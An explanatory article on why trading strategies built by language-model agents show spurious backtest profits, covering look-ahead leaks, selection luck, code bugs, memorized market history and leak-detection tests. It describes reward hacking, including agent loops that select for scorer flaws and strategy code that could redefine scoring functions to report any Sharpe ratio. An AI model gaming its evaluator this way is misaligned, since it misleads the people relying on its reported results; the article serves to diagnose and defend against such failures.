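# Spurious Profits in Trading Strategies Generated by Language-Model Agents

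## How agents search for trading strategies and what a backtest measures

A trading strategy is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell, when, and in what amounts. Before risking money on one, traders usually run a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on historical data. Until recently, a person had to think of the rule, write the program and study the result. Language-model agents, in which a model such as GPT or Claude plans its own steps and operates software tools, can now do all of this and repeat it hundreds of times.

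Trading strategies generated by language-model agents often look excellent in backtests, but many of the profits are not real. A spurious success is a good backtest result that does not reflect an ability to earn money on new data. Finance researchers warned about such results well before language models existed. Agents make many more attempts, and they leave the person who reads the final figure further removed from the code that produced it.

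### One round of the loop

The programming site freeCodeCamp gives a worked example and reports most of its numbers. An engineer agent writes and tests strategies, a critic agent looks for weaknesses, and a coordinator agent decides which version to keep. The strategies trade nine US exchange-traded funds, each of which holds a basket of shares but trades like a single share. At the end of each month, the starting strategy looks for funds whose price has risen over the past 126 trading days and whose trading volume has increased. It holds the two strongest, or cash if none qualifies.

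Each round begins with a proposal, and in this one the critic suggested moving everything into cash whenever the broad US market had fallen over the same 126 days. The engineer wrote the change as a new Python file, and a fixed program ran the backtest and returned the scores. On the years 2005–2017, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, rose from 0.424 to 0.611. On 2018–2021, the years used to compare versions, it fell from 0.542 to 0.321. The selection rule, set before there were any results, required a new version to do at least as well as the old one on those later years. The coordinator therefore rejected the new version and kept the old strategy as the baseline for later versions. The third version kept the market filter but changed how the strategy chose and weighted its funds, and it narrowly failed the same test.

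Systems differ in how much the agent can change. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write no code during the search. One composes formulas from an approved list of operations, and another changes one configuration of a forecasting model at a time. A separate program that the agents cannot edit computes the score, and a record of past results guides the next proposal.

The same loop works outside finance. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model, and that it ran 700 experiments in two days. The agent had one file to edit, one metric and a fixed time limit per experiment. Karpathy remarked that agents could search in this way on any metric that takes reasonably little computation to evaluate. A backtest on daily prices meets this condition because it takes very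 little computation.

In finance, all these loops produce a fixed strategy or predictive signal. Other agents make each trade themselves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes "alpha miners", which look for signals, from "trader agents", which decide whether to buy, hold or sell. *TradingAgents* (2024) is in the second group. It imitates a trading firm, with language models playing seven roles, including a news analyst, a trader and a risk manager.

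The two designs can mislead in different ways. A fixed strategy is code that anyone can read and rerun without the model, but its profits may still come from luck or a bug. When the model makes every trade, its training data may include events from after the simulated date. In a backtest covering March 2021, for example, the model may have been trained on news from April 2021, and reading the code would not reveal this. Testing only on dates after the model's knowledge cutoff largely avoids the problem, because its training data contains little or nothing from that period. A model that generates a fixed strategy can also draw on history from its training data, but only through the rule it chooses. If it writes the date of a crash into that rule, a reader can find it there.

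### A backtest worked by hand

The example below uses invented closing prices for one share and a simple moving-average rule. If today's close is above the average of the last three closes, the strategy holds the share tomorrow. Otherwise it holds cash, which earns nothing. Each purchase or sale costs 0.10% of the amount traded, the rate freeCodeCamp used.

| Day | Close | Three-day average | Signal at the close | Position during the day | Share's return | Cost | Strategy's return |
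|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 101 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 103 | 101.33 | share | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 104 | 102.67 | share | share | +0.97% | 0.10% | +0.87% |
| 5 | 102 | 103.00 | cash | share | −1.92% | 0 | −1.92% |
| 6 | 101 | 102.33 | cash | cash | −0.98% | 0.10% | −0.10% |
| 7 | 104 | 102.33 | share | cash | +2.97% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 106 | 103.67 | share | share | +1.92% | 0.10% | +1.82% |

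At the close of day 5 the price is below its average, so the rule sells for day 6. Selling incurs the cost but avoids a loss of 0.98%. At the close of day 6 the price is still below the average, so the rule stays out of the market and misses the big rise on day 7. The table follows a common simplification in daily backtests by pricing each trade at the previous close, while a real order the next morning would get a somewhat different price.

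The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. To annualise a daily figure, multiply it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return − daily risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of daily returns

Over days 4 to 8, the strategy's average return is 0.134%, with a standard deviation of 1.387%. With a risk-free rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio is 15.87 × 0.134 ÷ 1.387, or about 1.5. Without trading costs, it would be 2.2.

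The Sharpe ratio of 1.5 means almost nothing here, although it would impress most investors if sustained over several years. The strategy made about 0.6% in total, while holding the share made 2.9%, and five days are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives a standard error for the Sharpe ratio that it credits to Lo: √((1 + SR²/2)/T), where SR is the daily ratio before annualising and T is the number of days. For five days, the annualised standard error is about 7, though this is only a rough guide because the formula suits long samples.

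Suppose the program omits the one-day delay, so that the position set by the signal at the close of day 7 earns that same day's return. With the same rule and prices, the strategy gains from the rise of 2.97%, avoids the fall on day 5, and shows a Sharpe ratio of 13.8 after costs. freeCodeCamp's program prevents this mistake with a single instruction that shifts every position by one day.

### Other measures, and how researchers divide the data

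Many agents search for signals first and leave the trading for later. A signal is usually scored by its information coefficient, the correlation between its predictions and the returns that followed. The score is 0 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The signals selected by Guo and colleagues typically score around 0.03 in absolute value, which means they account for roughly 0.1 per cent of the variation in returns. A signal that weak can still make money across many shares and many days if trading on it costs less than it earns.

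Investors also want to know whether a profit required any skill. Beta is the return explained by exposure to the market or other common factors, and alpha is the return left over. For a single market factor, the relation is:

strategy return − risk-free return = alpha + beta coefficient × (market return − risk-free return) + noise

The beta coefficient measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market. Suppose the market earns 20% above the risk-free rate in a year and a strategy with a coefficient of 0.8 earns 18% above it. Market exposure accounts for 16 points, which an investor could have had from a cheap index fund. The other 2 points are alpha, or luck. (The field also uses "alpha" loosely for any predictive signal, hence "alpha miners".)

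To distinguish lasting patterns from accidental ones, researchers divide historical data into periods. The agent develops the strategy on training data. Validation data is used to rank candidates during the search, and held-out data is used only to test the final choice. freeCodeCamp trained on 2005–2017, validated on 2018–2021 and held out 2022–2025, keeping the held-out prices out of the agents' workspace until the strategy was final. Guo and colleagues trained their forecasting model on 2010–2019, reserving the end of that period for validation. They left out 2020 as a buffer and held out 2021–2025.

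The division is meant to catch overfitting, which means fitting a strategy to the accidents of one historical sample, so that it performs worse on new data. freeCodeCamp's market filter looks like an example. But with four years of daily returns, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so a drop of 0.22 is hardly proof that the filter does harm, though it does remove the reason for adding it.

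Many published studies don't report these precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems and found that chronological data splits were reported for 50 and trading costs for 47.

### Four sources of spurious success

It helps to sort false profits by what went wrong, because a test that exposes one fault can miss another completely.

A backtest has **look-ahead bias** when a simulated decision uses information that nobody had on that date, as in the hand-worked example without its one-day wait. A one-day lag in the backtest removes only the simplest form. For instance, freeCodeCamp's program gives each strategy the prices for the whole period at once, so a strategy that looked up next week's price would run without an error message. Held-out data may not reveal the leak, since it is usually present there too. In *What survives honest evaluation?*,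 Gencay (2026) planted a signal that contained the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 in the design period and 51 in the held-out years.

**Selection among many trials.** A trial is one strategy variant whose backtest result was seen during the search. Even if every calculation is correct and every input legitimate, the best result will overstate how good the strategy is, because the best of many trials tends to be lucky. Among ten worthless and unrelated strategies, each with four years of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio near 0.8 on average. Testing on fresh data detects this problem well. Statistical corrections for the number of trials also exist, but they address only luck. Gencay's planted signal, for example, passed one with the highest possible score.

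Code may not do what its author intended. A program may sort a list the wrong way round and buy the weakest shares, or include a filter that never takes effect. The backtest then measures a different strategy, so its profit is not evidence for the original idea. A bug that lets in later prices belongs under future information, because those prices inflate the result. A second agent may not notice the error. freeCodeCamp's critic, reviewing the third version, recommended replacing a volume filter that this version had already dropped.

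**Exploitation of the evaluator.** The evaluator is the code that runs the backtest and computes the score. A strategy can profit from gaps in this code, for example by trading amounts that no real market could absorb at the recorded price. Strategy code may also be able to alter the evaluator directly. In freeCodeCamp's design, strategy code runs in the same process as the scoring functions, so a strategy file that redefined those functions could return any Sharpe ratio. Nothing in the example's modest scores suggests that this happened. freeCodeCamp states that its isolation guards against accidents but not against hostile code.

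### Reward hacking without intent

Reward hacking means raising an agent's score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories, including "specification gaming", which satisfies the letter of an objective but violates its purpose, and "reward tampering", which interferes with the scoring mechanism. Some writers use "reward hacking" only for tampering. In the broader sense, all four sources of spurious success can lead to reward hacking once a search rewards them.

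The broad sense requires no intent to cheat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that an optimiser need not understand a flaw in its scorer, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to select for the flaw. Each backtest score can be treated as the strategy's true merit plus an error. The loop discards versions whose errors lower the score and builds on those whose errors raise it, so an agent that makes honest mistakes in both directions ends up keeping the ones in its favour. Guo and colleagues add that memory makes this worse, because an agent may store a leak that scored well as a successful precedent and reuse it in later rounds.

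Wahi points out that a scorer which overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour some candidates over others. For example, a backtest that charges too little for trading inflates the scores of strategies that trade often, so a loop that keeps every improvement will drift towards frequent trading even without being told to.

Trading is unusually vulnerable to this process. True edges are small, as an information coefficient of 0.03 suggests, so even a minor error can outweigh them. Returns are also very noisy. In one of Gencay's experiments, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine held-out years. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its measured Sharpe ratio is two standard errors above zero.

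Researchers also can't rerun history to check a result. Xia and colleagues contrast markets with games such as chess and Go, where a program can simulate play exactly. If a chess program wins in a suspicious way, its developers can have it play another thousand games. A researcher who doubts a trading result for 2018–2021 has only one record of those years, and the agent has often used it many times already.

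## A trading signal that used volume from later in the day

AQuA's agents write no code during the search because a false signal got past review in an earlier version where they did. Guo and colleagues describe the failure in an appendix. One agent wrote the features, which are numbers computed from market data and used as inputs to a forecasting model. A second agent reviewed each feature's code for look-ahead bias before training began. One feature was meant to show how far a share's trading had progressed by a given minute. The reviewer approved it even though the code divided the volume since the open by the current day's total volume, which nobody knows until the close.

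### What the denominator gives away

Suppose 4 million shares of a company have changed hands by 11:00, and the day ends with a total of 10 million. The faulty code gives 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 for 11:00. A correct version might divide by the average daily volume over earlier days, say 8 million, and give 0.50. Neither number looks suspicious. The fault shows only when days with the same morning have different afternoons (volumes in millions):

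| Afternoon | Volume by 11:00 | Volume after 11:00 | Day's total | Faulty ratio at 11:00 | Correct ratio at 11:00 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Heavy | 4 | 12 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At 11:00 a trader can't tell these three days apart by volume, and the correct ratio is the same on all of them. The faulty ratio is low when heavy trading is still to come. A model that is also given the morning's volume can calculate the remaining volume exactly. If 4 million shares have traded and the faulty ratio is 0.40, the day's total is 10 million, so 6 million have yet to trade.

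Heavy trading tends to accompany large price moves, so future volume could help a model predict the size of a move, but not, by itself, its direction. To profit, the model could combine volume with some clue about direction, such as the morning's trend. Guo and colleagues don't explain how their model profited from the leak or report the score it reached. They also mention a second feature with the same fault, which mixed minute-by-minute data with daily summaries, so its midday value used a summary that already included the afternoon.

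### Why the reviewer approved it

According to Guo and colleagues, the reviewer considered what the feature was meant to compute, a ratio of past volume, but did not trace which minutes of data the code read. The author agent had made the same mistake. Guo and colleagues conclude that one model's review of another's code is useful as advice but does not guarantee that the code is correct.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers miss such flaws, using 48 pairs of synthetic backtests. Each pair contained a strategy with a planted flaw and a sound version of the same strategy. In the first test, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed the code without being told which flaws to look for. It caught all six cases of plain look-ahead, such as a signal computed from a future return, but only one of six in which the code prepared its data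 using the full sample, for example by scaling prices with an average that includes later years. That flaw is the closest to AQuA's denominator, since both bring future data into a routine calculation. The model also raised false alarms on 45 of the 48 sound versions, so its warnings were of little use.

The same model did much better when given a list of eight possible flaws. It caught all 48 planted flaws, but wrongly flagged 10 of the 48 sound versions. Adding to the prompt that sound backtests were common eliminated these false alarms. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 sound versions. These were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. But AQuA's reviewer missed the future information even though it had been assigned to look for it, so naming the general problem may not be enough.

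Agreement among several reviewers can also mislead. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system whose agent writes code for trading signals. Four models each reviewed the same 30 signals and judged all of them free of leaks. But all 30 had already passed an automated leak test. Since none had a known leak, the models' agreement is little evidence of whether they would have noticed one.

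*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's judgement with checks by ordinary programs. Four coding agents found their own data on the web and built backtests for a simulated investor. The language model's checks would have accepted 11% of sessions, but the programs found a fault in every one of those. Sessions also failed for reasons other than look-ahead. Of 120 agent sessions, 25 delivered the strategy the investor wanted. Of those 25, 15 kept their data within the permitted dates, and 14 of the 15 also ran a backtest without look-ahead. None of the 14 supplied trades that reproduced its reported returns.

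### Why held-out data seldom removes a leak

A leak recurs in new data, unlike the chance patterns behind overfitting. The faulty code divides by the full day's volume in both 2014 and 2024, and that total contains information about the afternoon. The feature predicts returns, but no trader could have computed it in time. This is why the planted signal in Gencay's experiment kept its high score in the held-out years.

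*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar case. Zhang tested 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. The only one that passed the formal tests relied on trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was supposed to predict. Zhang now treats such results as descriptions of the market, not as evidence for a strategy.

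It is therefore odd that AQuA's volume ratio lost its high score after what Guo and colleagues call "a clean re-split of the evaluation window". They don't say how they made the new split, what the scores were before and after, or whether they recomputed the feature. If they only moved the boundary between two periods, the leak should have survived, but it would have disappeared if they had rebuilt the feature at each minute from the data available by then. Part of the score may also have come from a different fault, such as overlap between the training and evaluation data. Without these details, the case is not evidence that a new split catches this sort of leak.

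The feature drew suspicion because its information coefficient was far higher than those of AQuA's other price and volume features, which are about 0.03 at most. A manual audit then traced the cause to the denominator. A leak that raised the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.03 would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Operators that read only the past

Guo and colleagues responded by preventing the agent from writing such a feature. It now works with a fixed registry of approved operations, called operators, each designed to use no later data. An operator that works across time, such as a moving average, uses a window ending at the current minute. One that compares shares, such as a ranking by volume, uses only values from the current minute. The agent also cannot change the data pipeline or the division into periods.

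If each operator satisfies this rule, so does any combination of them. Suppose the value of a series x at every minute s depends only on data up to s. An operator applied at minute t uses only values of x from t or earlier, so its output at t also depends only on data up to t. The output series therefore has the same property as x, and the same argument applies when another operator takes it as input, however long the formula is.

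An agent can use these operators to add up the volume since the open, average the totals of earlier days, and divide one by the other. At 11:00, it cannot request that day's volume through to the close.

This safety measure also narrows the range of ideas an agent can test. An agent that needs an operation missing from the registry has to wait for a person to add it. Zhang's system is stricter. The language model submits its hypotheses as structured data, not code, and the main version recognises only two kinds of options trade and three kinds of observation. All three are based on past prices, so a hypothesis about volume could not be entered. Zhang accepts that the vocabulary is deliberately small. Neither Zhang nor Guo and colleagues measure how many good strategies their restrictions exclude.

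The guarantee also depends on the operators being correct. Xia and colleagues give the example of a centred moving average, which averages values from before and after the current date. If such an operator entered the registry, every formula that used it would leak future data, even if the agent followed all the rules.

Wrong timestamps are harder to spot. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes the time that data describes from the time it becomes available. The total volume for 3 March, for example, becomes available only after that day's close. Suppose a database stamps it with the date alone, and the program reads this as midnight at the start of the day. A moving average calculated at 11:00 that day will then include the afternoon's trading, even though the moving-average operator uses only earlier timestamps. AQuA's second faulty feature could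 return this way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their design still relies on correct operators, timestamps and data preparation.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule on data from 2026: buy a share for a day after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and bet against it after the opposite. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines appeared only at their publication time and trades started at the next open. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close, which the first version traded at a price set before the news existed.

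In the same study, Wang let the language-model agents see the evening's headlines before they decided, but their returns did not measurably improve. Their orders were still filled at the next morning's open, when prices had already reacted. So a leak of this kind inflates a backtest mostly when the simulation also allows trades at prices from before the news.

### Randomising the future

When agents are free to write code, it makes sense to test what the code does, and Wang's benchmark includes such a test. Language models trade 56 large US shares, making a decision after every fifth close. Their returns came largely from market exposure. The program records everything each agent is shown and every order it gives. It then picks a cut day, makes three copies of the market with random prices and headlines after that day, and replays the recorded orders on each copy. Everything shown to the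 agent up to the cut must stay identical, byte for byte. If anything changes, later data must have reached the agent. The replay requires no new calls to the language model.

Wang planted four leaks, one at a time, in four recorded runs from each of three years, making 48 cases. The original test cut each period at 30%, 55% and 80% of its length. A second version moved each cut to the nearest day when the agent made a decision.

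| Planted leak | Caught in 2026, original cuts | Caught in 2020 and 2022, original cuts | Caught in all years, cuts on decision days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News matched by calendar date | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Next trading day's return shown | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times four hours early | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Some headlines dated three days early | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

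The original test missed 12 leaks because of where its cuts fell. Suppose an agent decides on Friday and is wrongly shown Monday's return. A cut on Friday makes Monday's return random, which changes Friday's record, so the test catches the leak. A cut on Monday or later leaves both the return and the record unchanged. With a cut on Thursday, the test never examines Friday. The test therefore catches the leak only if a cut falls on the decision day, and none of the three cuts in 2026 did. After Wang moved the cuts, the test caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered program.

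The test would need to cut the data partway through the day to catch the leak in AQuA's volume ratio, because the leak happens within a single day. If the test cuts at 11:00 and replaces the 6 million shares traded after that with, say, 2 million, the faulty ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.67, while the correct one stays at 0.50. If it cuts at the close, the day's volume doesn't change, so the faulty ratio passes.

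*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* used a related test on its agent's code before the four models reviewed it. The test alters all the data after a chosen date and rejects any signal whose earlier values change. It then recomputes the signal on a shortened history, which also catches certain indexing mistakes. In Python, for instance, position −1 in a list means the last item, so a program that steps back past the start of the data can pick up a price from the end.

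Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass covers only the dates and alterations the test tried, while a single changed signal value proves a leak. Fonseca built 33 data pipelines with leaks designed to be hard to detect, and a test of this type missed 18 of them. In some, the leak fell between the sampled dates. In others, the signal depended on whether a future value was above a threshold, and the alteration did not move the value across it. For example, a rule that trades whenever the day's volume exceeds 1 million shares makes the same trade at 6 million as at 10 million.

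Fonseca also proves that no program can determine, for every possible pipeline, whether it leaks future data. The proof uses a pipeline that releases a future price early only if some other program eventually stops running. To certify the pipeline as leak-free, a checker would have to determine whether that program ever stops, which no general method can do. The difficulty arises when the time at which some data becomes available can depend on the values of other data. Fonseca's own checker forbids this and reads the pipeline's declared availability times without running it. It caught all 33 leaks, but it also rejected 15 of 20 sound pipelines, including some that subtracted a future value from itself and so didn't use it. Both sets were built to be difficult, so these rates do not apply to ordinary code.

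A replay also misses hindsight introduced before the simulation began. Wang's 56 shares are those of today's largest companies. An equal investment in all of them gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%, partly because the list over-represents companies that went on to succeed. Randomising later prices leaves the list unchanged, so the test can't detect this advantage. It also can't detect hindsight from a language model's training data.

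### The strategy AQuA reports

Guo and colleagues report a strong positive result when the agent is limited to approved changes. The result comes from the half of AQuA that adjusts a forecasting model, using features the agent did not write. The model predicts each US share's return over the next thirty minutes. The strategy buys shares with high scores and bets against those with low scores in equal amounts, so market-wide rises and falls should largely cancel out.

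In the held-out years 2021–2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 after trading costs of 2 basis points, and it was positive in every year. In a walk-forward test, which chooses each parameter from earlier data and applies it to the following period, the ratio was about 2.00. The formula from the earlier hand-worked example gives a standard error of about 0.45 for five years of daily returns, so a single strategy with no edge would rarely reach 2.00 by luck.

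It is less clear that the held-out years played no part in designing the strategy. Guo and colleagues state that they used those years only for the final evaluation of the forecasting model. But they also had to choose how to turn its forecasts into trades, and they report how two of those choices affected the held-out result. Removing the influence of whole industries raised the Sharpe ratio to 2.15, and then adjusting position sizes to recent volatility raised it to 2.50. At the least, they measured the held-out performance of more than one version of the strategy.

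This does not show that they chose the steps because of those measurements. Both are common practice, and the ratio after the first step was similar in the training and held-out periods. But only the walk-forward result is labelled "no hindsight", which suggests that the 2.50 may involve some. The walk-forward figure is safer, but it could still reflect hindsight if someone decided which steps to include after seeing the later years, even though its parameters were chosen from past data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that only their rules and discipline keep the held-out data separate, and that a person with access to the stored data could look at it.

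A leak in the fixed part of the system is also possible. The model's information coefficient of 0.084 is nearly three times that of the best single feature tested, and an unusually high score was the warning sign in the earlier failure. This score could be legitimate, because the model combines many weak inputs, and simpler models using the same data scored progressively lower, down to 0.025 for a linear one. But all the models share the same data preparation, so comparing them can't rule out a common fault. The natural check would be to rerun the system with the data cut off at different times of day, but outsiders can't do this because Guo and colleagues do not disclose the full feature set or how they scaled it.

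The profit also depends on low trading costs. A strategy that replaced its whole portfolio once a day would pay about 5% of its value a year at 2 basis points per replacement, and 10% at 4 basis points. Wang, by comparison, charges at least 5 basis points per trade. A strategy based on thirty-minute forecasts might trade more often than once a day, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often theirs does. AQuA's strategy has not yet traded live, so its actual trading costs are unknown.

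## Trading agents whose profits fall after their knowledge cutoff

Even when every price and headline in a backtest is correctly dated, the agent's language model may have learned what happened next from later news reports, earnings summaries and market commentary in its training data.

### What models remember about markets

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients. At one point the next day, its shares were up about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price rose or fell. The model could answer "unknown", but it assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If this model reads the loan announcement in a backtest and buys the shares, the trade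 alone is not enough to tell whether it judged the news well or remembered the result.

Models can also remember specific numbers. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing levels with less than 1% error for dates within its training period. Its errors for later dates were very large. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), the same study found that GPT-4o could recall the dates of Wall Street Journal headlines.

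### Five agents on either side of the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested whether such memories inflate trading results. They ran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, and let them trade the shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. One test period, April to September 2021, fell well before the cutoff, and the other, July to December 2024, came after it. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.79% and 13.35%. Every agent did much worse in the later period:

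| Agent | Fall in total return | Fall in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| FinMem | 71.85% | 51–62% |
| FinAgent | 50–72% | 51–62% |
| QuantAgent | 50–72% | 51.48% |
| FinCON | 50–72% | 62.23% |
| TradingAgents | 50.18% | 55.68% |

The ranges in the table run from the smallest fall to the largest, and are for results that Li and colleagues chart without stating the numbers. For TradingAgents, a fall of 55.68% would reduce a Sharpe ratio from 2.0 to 0.89.

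Li and colleagues overstate this drop when they call it a collapse to "a statistical zero", because the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. In their own later experiment, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets tested. On Nvidia, it made 59.28%, compared with 27.81% from holding the share. One year on six volatile assets is weak evidence of skill, but it doesn't fit the claim that nearly every agent fails when tested on dates after its model's knowledge cutoff.

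The market's return was similar in the two periods, but different companies led it, and a strategy that suits one half-year may fail in another. By the formula used for the hand-worked backtest, a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 2.0 to 0.89 is well within one standard error. All five agents fell, but they used the same model, shares and dates, so they don't count as five independent tests.

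Benhenda's experiment is useful because it includes strategies that have no memory. It uses five large technology shares and almost the same design, over two periods in which holding the shares returned 25.32% and 24.75%. The table shows how many percentage points above or below those returns each strategy finished.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
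| Agent using DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Agent using Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Agent using Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

Random weights, which involve no memory, lost 10 points between the periods. The language models lost more, which is what memory would produce, but two half-years are too little data to show how much of their fall memory explains.

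False memories may also contribute to the fall in profits. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong recall of nearby events caused more forecasting error than missing knowledge did. A model that misremembers late 2023 could trade badly in 2024, and the fall in its profits would then overstate the advantage it had lost.

### More direct tests of memory

Li and colleagues tried to detect memory within a single period by changing the evidence. In one scenario, they rewrote Nvidia's May 2022 earnings report so that revenue missed expectations, but left the prices unchanged. Across many such changes, FinMem kept the same prediction 82% of the time and TradingAgents 69%. They conclude that the agents were repeating memorized history, but an agent that gives little weight to news would also keep its prediction, even if it had memorized nothing. Making the same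 changes on dates after the cutoff would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that exposure to a period can inflate results for that period. They trained two small models further on financial data from 2020–2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 51.61% to 72.16% for one and from 54.73% to 76.52% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth for both. The test period was the same before and after the training, so a change in market conditions can't explain the gain.

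They also put 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3. Average scores ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the effects of news events. These models are now old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Wang ran a similar check on newer models in November 2026, asking them without any data how particular shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

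Yet GPT-5.6 Luna did not forecast better when it saw the companies' real names. Wang also compared 43 pairs of trading runs that differed only in whether the agent saw real names and dates. The runs with names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average and had greater exposure to the market in 38 pairs, but they did not produce significant alphas more often than the masked runs. So a model can remember a period without using that memory when it trades. Wang cautions that other prompts might lead a model to use it, and the study used small and mid-size models, not the strongest available.

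### When the model only writes the rule

A model that only writes a fixed strategy can still build market history from its training data into the rules. Suppose someone asks for a strategy to test on US sector funds from 2018 to 2022. A current model was trained on text describing how technology shares led for much of that time, the market recovered quickly from the March 2020 crash, and energy shares did well in 2022. It might propose holding technology funds, buying back soon after a crash, and moving into energy when inflation rises. Each choice sounds reasonable, and the code would use only past prices.

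Testing the code would not reveal a leak, and held-out data doesn't help if the model has read about the held-out years. Hiding the held-out prices, as freeCodeCamp did, doesn't change what a model learned in training. The choice of assets alone can matter a great deal, as Wang's list of today's largest companies showed.

A person designing a trading rule today also knows what happened in 2020, but a language model may have memorized far more detail about individual shares, and it can use that detail to generate hundreds of candidate rules. The danger is smaller for a system such as AQuA, which bets on some shares and against others for thirty minutes at a time. Knowing that technology shares did well in 2023 does little to help predict which share will rise in a given half hour.

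The size of this effect is hard to measure. The closest evidence comes from FactFin, Li and colleagues' system for writing strategy code. When it used code generation alone, its predictions stayed the same after 62% of the changes to Apple's data and 67% of those to Tesla's. These rates were only slightly lower than those for TradingAgents, which uses a language model to make every trade. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that writing code does not remove the model's reliance on memory, but a simple price rule would also ignore most changes to the news.

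The full version of FactFin lowered the two figures to 31% and 34% by choosing strategies that change their predictions when the data changes. The measure was therefore part of the objective and no longer an independent test. A more direct experiment would be to ask one model for two sets of rules, naming the assets and period in only one request, and test both sets on the same years.

### Testing after the cutoff

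The simplest remedy is to test a strategy only on data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is easy when the strategy is a fixed rule, because a researcher can save the code and run it later. But for a new model, only a few months of such data exist, too little to tell skill from luck.

Researchers also need to know where the model's knowledge really ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured this with 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each question offered three or four possible answers. To avoid rewarding guesswork, they excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would answer about 27% of the remaining questions correctly.

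GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B performed no better than chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Testing after the stated date was therefore safe for both models, though for Llama it may have excluded usable years. Some developers, including DeepSeek for V3.2, publish no cutoff. The results of Qian and colleagues suggest that V3.2's knowledge includes facts from the third quarter of 2024, which is half of the period Benhenda treated as unseen.

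Web search can expose a model to later information even when it is forecasting events after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each model's explanation of a forecast into separate claims, estimated how much each claim influenced the answer, and checked when it became public. On questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoffs, later information accounted for less than 1% of the influence when the models had no search tool. With a search tool restricted to earlier dates, the share rose to 17–19%, because web pages can carry wrong dates or change after publication. Checking every claim before the final answer reduced the share to about 3–4%.

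Live tests avoid this problem because the future pages don't exist yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), for example, collects forecasts of economic statistics before their release.

### Instructions and self-reports

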